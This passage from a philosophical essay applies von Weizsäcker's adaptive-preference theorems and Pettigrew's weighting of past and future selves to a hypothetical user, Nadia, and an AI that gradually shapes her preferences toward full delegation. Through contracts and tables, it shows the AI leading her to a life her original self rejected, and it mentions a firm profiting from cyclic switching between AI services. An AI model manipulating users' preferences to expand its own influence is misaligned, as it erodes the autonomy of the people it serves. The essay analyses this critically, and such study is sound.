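His second theorem reverses the implication. If no improvement sequence is circular, and the person's long-run demand doesn't depend on their initial preferences, then their preferences are adaptive. Under these conditions, a fixed scale also ranks basket y above basket x exactly when some sequence of improvements leads from x to y. Economists could use this scale much as they use fixed preferences. Von Weizsäcker (2014), in *Adaptive Preferences and Institutional Stability*, presents the two theorems together as an equivalence between adaptive preferences and the absence of circular sequences.

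Cheragh's preferences aren't adaptive, because she stops wanting to have written the novel once she has written it. If she could unwrite it, she would go back and forth forever. Nadia's preferences between her two lives do meet the definition, because neither life makes her want the other. But she might get from one to the other through a third, such as one in which the AI manages only her money.

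| Life whose preferences Nadia has | Self-run life | AI manages only her money | Delegated life |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-run life | 6 | 7 | 2 |
| AI manages only her money | 5 | 8 | 9 |
| Delegated life | 1 | 7 | 18 |

Nadia would refuse to go straight to full delegation, but she would accept help with her money and, once used to that, she would accept the rest. She would never want to go back. Von Weizsäcker's short proof for utilities on a common scale shows why. It assumes that people value each basket most once they are used to it. Nadia's utility then rises when she makes a move she prefers, and can't fall as she gets used to the result. Here it goes from 6 to 7, then 8, 9 and finally 18. No further improvement could return her to the self-run life, because that life would have to be worth more than 18 to her, and it is never worth more than 6.

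The theorem's only reassurance is that Nadia won't go round in circles, and its implications for AI are rather worrying. Von Weizsäcker suggests that if improvements lead from one basket to another but not back, the second is in a certain sense better. By that standard, the delegated life is better than the self-run one, even though the self who made the first move ranks it last. He regards something similar as a strength of market economies, where people he calls "preference entrepreneurs" carry out projects that most citizens would have rejected beforehand but later agree were improvements. The same success could be claimed for an AI that led Nadia into the delegated life, and her approval would be open to the same doubts as before.

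The conditions also limit what it can show about her. Von Weizsäcker assumes that baskets contain quantities of goods that can vary smoothly, and that more of every good is always better. Preferences must be continuous, so very small changes in a basket or the person's tastes can't overturn a definite preference. For two goods, his regularity condition requires that a person's indifference curves before and after a change of taste coincide or cross only once. With more than two goods, he also assumes that if someone can improve from x to z by way of y, some mixture of x and z would serve as an intermediate step.

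Nadia's choice is between a few whole lives, and von Weizsäcker gives an example with three baskets in which the theorem fails. Someone used to A prefers B to A and A to C. Someone used to B prefers C to B and B to A. Someone used to C prefers A to C and C to B. These preferences are adaptive, because after each switch the person still prefers the new basket to the old one. But the person goes from A to B to C and back to A. If A, B and C were three AI services, a company that owned all of them could charge a fee for every switch.

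The theorem also assumes that the basket determines the preferences. Von Weizsäcker leaves other people's influence out of the proofs, although he argues that imitation fits his hypothesis. An AI could give Nadia the same income, work and friends in two ways, and leave her content in one case and restless in the other, so that life would not induce a single set of preferences. The second theorem also requires that her long-run choice not depend on her original preferences. Her choice does depend on them, since she would stay with the self-run life if she began there and with the delegated life if she had got used to it. In such cases, he expects people will often settle for something better than the nearby alternatives but not the best available.

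His theorems contain no weights, so they can't show whether an announced weight will prove correct. Nadia's preferences between the two original lives are adaptive, yet under the falling weight the correct announcement still alternates between 0.4 and 0.2.

### When a later self reopens the weights

Nadia's present self could break the loop by fixing the weights before the AI starts. If she fixes the later self's weight at 0.2, the AI leaves her alone. If she fixes it at 0.4, the AI shapes her completely, which may be a bad result but isn't circular. She could also fix a formula instead of a number. If she chooses the falling weight and the AI applies it state by state, the AI stops at 0.375. In each case, the AI's behaviour can't change the rule it uses to score that behaviour.

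But this works only while the rule stays in force. When the first contract ends, the Nadia who decides whether to renew it is no longer the one who fixed the weights. On Pettigrew's view, each self uses her own weights when she decides, and rationality puts few constraints on them. A self whose preferences the AI has shaped can therefore give herself a weight of 1 without making a mistake in decision theory, though she may be selfish.

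Nadia doesn't even have to change the formula. Suppose that after the first contract she has reached 0.375 and values her life at 10.5. She adopts the same falling weight but now measures shaping from 0.375. Suppose also that she is as reluctant to go further as her original self was to begin, so her own utility again falls at a rate of 4 as x rises. The calculation is then the same as before with 10.5 in place of 6, and the AI shapes her by another 0.375. Only 0.25 remains when the third contract starts, and the AI shapes her by that full amount.

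| Contract | Shaping at the start | Shaping at the end | Nadia's utility for her life at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0 | 0.375 | 10.5 |
| Second | 0.375 | 0.75 | 15 |
| Third | 0.75 | 1 | 18 |

The three contracts add up to complete shaping, which scores 5.2 under the original Nadia's formula, below the 6 for leaving her alone. Every calculation has one correct answer, and every Nadia applies the same formula. But each treats herself as the starting point, so they reach a result that the first Nadia would have rejected.

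Giving weight to the original self at renewal would help only if the weight were very large. Pettigrew argues that people may, and sometimes must, give weight to past selves. Suppose that after the third contract Nadia gives her original self a weight of p and her current self a weight of 1 − p. If we ignore how she would feel after the AI had gone, keeping the AI scores 2p + 18 × (1 − p) and ending the arrangement scores 6p + 1 × (1 − p). She should end the arrangement only if p is above 17/21, or about 0.81. Few people would give that much weight to a self from thirty years earlier.

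The original Nadia could keep the AI at 0.375 only by making her formula binding on later contracts, with shaping always measured from her own values. The later Nadia could then object that her predecessor had this power only because she came first. The original Nadia could answer that the AI had shaped the person objecting. That answer is strong if only the AI has changed the later Nadia. It is much weaker if she has also trained as a nurse, cared for a dying parent and come to want help for reasons of her own, yet the binding formula would still overrule her.

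A less restrictive contract might let later selves change the weights to reduce how much the AI could shape them, but not to increase it unless they had first lived without the AI for a while. The AI would then gain nothing by making Nadia want more of its influence, at least while it was still influencing her. But she might have to wait for a change she had good reason to want, and she would still have to decide how long she must live without the AI before she counted as the person entitled to choose.
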